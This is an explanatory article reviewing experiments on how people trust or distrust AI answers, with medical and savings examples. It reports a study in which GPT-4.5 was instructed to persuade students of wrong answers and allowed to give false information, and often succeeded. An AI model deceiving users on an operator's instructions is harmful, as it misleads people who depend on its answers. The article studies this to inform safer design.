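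Students saw the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but not in the second (128 students). In both, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the model was right about half the time. A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned this feedback at random. Its fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the model always argued for a wrong answer.

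| Share of students who adopted the model's fifth answer | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to whether it persuaded students. A model that had been wrong all four times still persuaded nearly half the students to abandon a correct answer they had felt almost certain of. Its arguments mattered, since a conversation with the model persuaded 42% of students in the same experiment, compared with 17% for a bare statement of its answer.

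Feedback made students much more careful with the model that was always wrong. But when the model that had been right four times in a row gave an argument for a wrong answer, 67% of students who had received feedback believed it, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Four right answers are weak evidence of reliability because, by the calculation used earlier for a home test, they are compatible with an error rate of up to about 53%.

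Students made both kinds of error in their first conversations, which were about questions they had answered confidently, before the model had a track record. In the first two experiments combined, when the model disagreed with them, students accepted 84% of its right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They could no longer do this on the fifth questions, which they had felt unsure about. Those questions may be closer to ordinary use, because people usually consult an assistant about things they are unsure of.

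Even students who noticed that the model was often wrong could not tell why. Students who received feedback and whose model was always wrong thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them, although someone had given the model such instructions. A saver in the same position would know to distrust the assistant, but not whether to suspect its information or its operator.

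These acceptance rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. But in a simpler experiment, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 inexperienced medical students AI explanations of diagnostic problems. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

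### Losing right answers

Another 2024 study, by Goh and colleagues, became a standard example of people distrusting correct AI answers. ChatGPT alone reasoned better about complex medical cases than doctors did, including doctors who were using it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the doctors may have distrusted correct answers. But a doctor who asked ChatGPT an incomplete question might never have received the correct answer, and the overall scores don't show which explanation is right.

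In a larger study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined people's conversations with the models. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use. Most people in this last group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

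When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than people using their usual sources. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as people using their usual sources.

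| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants missed right answers in two ways. First, they often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and participants supplied more in only 7 of those. Second, they often failed to use the models' relevant suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

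More trust would not have solved either problem. A participant who believed everything the models said would still have missed the conditions they never mentioned, and would have accepted many irrelevant ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

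Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario did not predict those of real people. A good score in a simulated conversation is therefore poor evidence that the public will use an assistant well.

The experiment took place in autumn 2024. OpenAI told The Star that its current models answer health questions much better than the one in the study (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026). That may well be true, but the models in the study already did well when they had all the facts, so better medical knowledge would help less than asking about missing symptoms. Newer models may also be better at asking. People might describe their own symptoms more fully than the invented ones in the experiment.

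The saver could lose the right answer in the same way, by forgetting to say how long they will leave the money alone.

### Three kinds of deference

People accept AI answers for different reasons, and a remedy that addresses one reason may do nothing about another. Karnatak and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deference. In uninformed deference, people accept an answer because it is the easiest thing to do. In informed deference, they accept it because of reliable signals that they can interpret. In misinformed deference, they accept it because misleading signals make doing so seem justified.

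A saver in a hurry who opens whichever account the assistant mentions first is making an uninformed choice to rely on it. A saver who relies on the assistant because they know it has done well on many similar questions is making an informed choice. A saver who accepts a made-up rate because the assistant claims to be 95% sure is misinformed, and may still have thought carefully about the answer.

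Most experiments don't record people's reasons, but some results fit these descriptions. In *The Decision to Verify*, people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where its accuracy was low. That looks mainly like uninformed deference. The students in Jones and colleagues' study had discussed each question before changing their minds, so the model's arguments probably misinformed them. The students who believed a wrong fifth answer after four right ones had real evidence for trusting it but gave that evidence too much weight.

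Many of the failures in Bean and colleagues' study fit none of the three, because participants never received the right answer or did not use it. Making users more suspicious would not help in these cases.

### Warnings and first answers

Developers usually try to reduce uninformed deference by displaying a warning. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* tested ChatGPT's warning, which tells users to check important information. In a randomised trial, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. Half the students also saw a prominent warning.

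The warning did not change how often students took the advice. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so we can't tell from the trial how many right or wrong answers the students accepted. But a warning that doesn't change what people do can't prevent many errors, and it presumably doesn't make them reject many right answers either.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, helps explain why warnings fail by distinguishing between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can be sceptical without checking, or check without finding the error. In one study it describes, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. A general warning also doesn't show the saver which part of an answer to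 check.

Another approach makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that encouraging deliberation can reduce overreliance, although people like such systems less. It also cites a study in which questions designed to make users reason about an answer helped them notice flawed claims.

Having people give their own answer first is not enough on its own to stop them from adopting the model's. In a study by Jones and colleagues, all the students gave a first answer and read that the model might be wrong and that they should think critically. Nearly nine in ten still adopted the model's final answer when they felt unsure and received no feedback. The study had no group that skipped the first answer, so giving one may have helped a little.

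Answering first could also lead people to reject more of the assistant's right answers. The more confident the students were in their first answer, the harder they were to persuade, which helps when that answer is right but can stop them from correcting a mistake. The saver might do better to also write down a reason for their answer, such as "A pays more in the first year", because they can then check whether the assistant has addressed it.

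### Highlights, labels and sources

Thinking harder about a misleading signal of an answer's reliability may not help people who are misinformed, so they need better signals. One option is to highlight the parts of an answer where the model's uncertainty is high. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, describe an earlier study in which highlighting reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

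In the earlier example, suppose highlighting leads the person to reject five more of the 20 wrong answers and five more of the 80 right ones. They now accept only 50% of the wrong answers instead of 75%, and still accept about 89% of the right ones, but they finish with 81 correct answers, exactly as before. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones here, so rejecting an extra 1% of the right answers cancels the gain from rejecting an extra 4% of the wrong ones.

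The same change could still be worthwhile if mistakes are expensive. With the saver's earlier figures, avoiding five wrong recommendations would save £450, and ignoring five right ones would lose only £50 in gains.

Warren and colleagues tested simpler indicators in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one answer about caring for a plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with a confidence label, a percentage, links to sources, sources plus a sentence expressing confidence, or no indicator. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

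The indicators and the correctness of the answers both had small effects on ratings. Participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. Among participants who saw an expression of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Low confidence lowered the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

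An indicator of this kind can therefore help only if it is accurate. If it shows too little or too much confidence, it may lead people to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The experiment can't show how often either would happen, because participants rated the answers and did not have to act on them. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer had a significant effect on their trust.

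In interviews before the experiment, some people thought "85% confident" meant an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate. One person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer so she wouldn't need to, which means even a well-calibrated percentage would mislead her.

Sources have done somewhat better than explanations in experiments. According to *Is That Clear?*, sources can help users reject more wrong answers, while explanations can make users rely on an answer more. Blanchard and colleagues suggest this is because sources make checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. But sources also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, and Warren and colleagues note that people who checked the sources still accepted some wrong answers.

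Refusals can be informative too, if users understand them. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, an assistant that answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the assistant declined 40–70% of questions, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to read a refusal as a sign of missing evidence. The assistant had also become more useful, which may partly explain why users interpreted refusals differently.

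### Training and feedback

Sadeddine and colleagues expect users to dismiss warnings as they dismiss cookie banners, and consider teaching people about language models the best long-term solution. But general training did not stop AI errors from misleading doctors in a trial reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into GPT-4o's suggestions for half the doctors, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. The course may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

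More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which learning where a particular AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, someone who knows that an assistant is good at general savings advice but unreliable on current rates can check the rates and accept more of the rest, avoiding wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

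Feedback can correct both uninformed and misinformed deference, because it shows people how often the answers they accepted were right. Among the confident students in Jones and colleagues' study, the always-wrong model persuaded 48% without feedback and 21% with it. But the students received the correct answer within minutes, while people who ask for financial advice may wait years to see how it turns out. Even then, a disappointing return may have causes other than the advice.

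Feedback can also mislead people if they learn too much from a few answers. A short run of right answers made the students more willing to believe a wrong one. A short run of wrong answers could also make people reject right ones. The home test described earlier gives a saver more answers to learn from and shows the correct rates on the same day.
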